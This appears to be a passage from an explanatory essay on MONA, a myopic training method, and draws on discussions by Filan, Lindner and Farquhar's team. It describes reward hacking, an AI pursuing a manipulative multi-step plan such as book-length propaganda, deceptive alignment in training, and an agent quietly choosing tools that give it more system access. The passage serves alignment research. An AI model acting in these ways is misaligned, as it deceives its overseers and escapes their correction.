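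Filan isn't sure that this move is the best example, because commentators took it seriously once they had seen it. He suggests that some opening moves that Go programs discovered would be harder to approve, since their purpose becomes clear only after about ten more moves. Lindner replies that judging an idea is often easier than inventing it. He says he can recognise an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of, so an agent trained on such judgements might become much better at research than its overseer.

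The theorem about expert approval only partly supports this, because it guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the expert but not that it does much better. Filan proposes testing this directly by training a Go program with a strong amateur's value function as its approval and seeing how far the program surpasses that player. Go would suit this test well because winning is a reliable measure of the true objective.

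MONA also gives up the practical advantage of waiting for results. If an agent sends an email to a customer, an ordinary training process can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but a MONA overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they would first improve the monitoring of reward hacking. They see it as a tool for more capable systems whose failures people can't reliably detect, where losing some good plans may be acceptable.

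### An overseer who imagines the wrong future

An overseer can also approve a bad plan because of a mistaken forecast. Filan discusses an example from a 2020 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer approves it, expecting the finished book to sell well. The overseer doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda for AI, so the approval rewards the first step of a long manipulative plan.

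In Filan's analysis, whether this happens depends on what the overseer foresees. An overseer who foresees neither the high sales nor the propaganda gives the paragraph no special approval, and one who foresees both disapproves of it. The dangerous case is an overseer who can predict that a plan will score well but not that it will do so in a bad way. Better forecasting can therefore make approval worse if it improves predictions of the proxy faster than it improves understanding of the plan.

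Lindner considers this case unlikely for a person who thinks through how a plan would work, but accepts that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan replies that it could also happen whenever an agent delegates. If the agent hires a contractor or starts another program with a clear target, the overseer may correctly expect the target to be met without being able to predict how. Lindner agrees that approving on this basis brings the outcome reward back into the current step, and says there is no general solution yet. This seems a serious limitation for practical agents, since delegating is often the most useful thing they can do.

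### Aims that training didn't reward

One-step training rewards short-sighted choices, but the resulting model may still have long-term aims. Heath cites work by Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisers as one motive for myopic training. They worried that a model could develop aims of its own and behave well during training only because this would help it pursue them later. A model with no aims beyond its current step would have no reason to do this, but training provides no direct check on a model's aims.

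An overseer might consider two software tools equally suitable, even though one would later give the agent more access to a company's systems. An agent with no long-term aims might pick either, but one that wants more access would pick the tool that provides it. Training would not correct this choice, because both tools get the same approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They claim only that MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, and they note that a model might still pursue such hacks because of a "character" it acquired in other ways.

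The experiment that started with a hacking policy only partly shows whether MONA can remove aims an agent already has. MONA removed the hacking because other actions received more approval. The same training wouldn't remove a long-term aim that never lowers the agent's approval, or one that the agent acts on only after training. A preference that lowers approval even slightly should become less common, but an experiment on a small grid can't show how reliably this happens in large language models.

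A short-sighted agent can also complete a long hack by accident, if each step happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues use a small example to show that lengthening the horizon doesn't have a consistent effect. An agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and gets −91. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that training searches for, which is plausible because a strategy that looks good while doing harm is usually hard to find by chance.

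### Selection around the training process

Even if each agent trains on one step at a time, a developer may choose between finished agents by their total reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training showed that an outer loop of selection like this can bring back behaviour that the one-step training doesn't reward.

MONA is exposed to this because it gives up some of the observed reward by design. In the test-writing task, the hacking agent scored higher on the tests that the models wrote for themselves, so a developer who used this score to choose between the two training methods would have picked ordinary reinforcement learning. The same could happen when a developer chooses a step size or a way of producing approval, or keeps the best of many training runs, because selecting on total observed reward favours whatever raised it, including successful hacks.

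The developer can instead select agents with an independent measure of the true objective, such as the high-quality tests in that experiment. This works only if such a measure exists, and using it often for selection would turn it into another proxy. Without one, the developer could choose between agents by how much the overseer approves of their individual actions. That keeps later rewards out of both selection and training, but it leaves the overseer's mistakes uncorrected.
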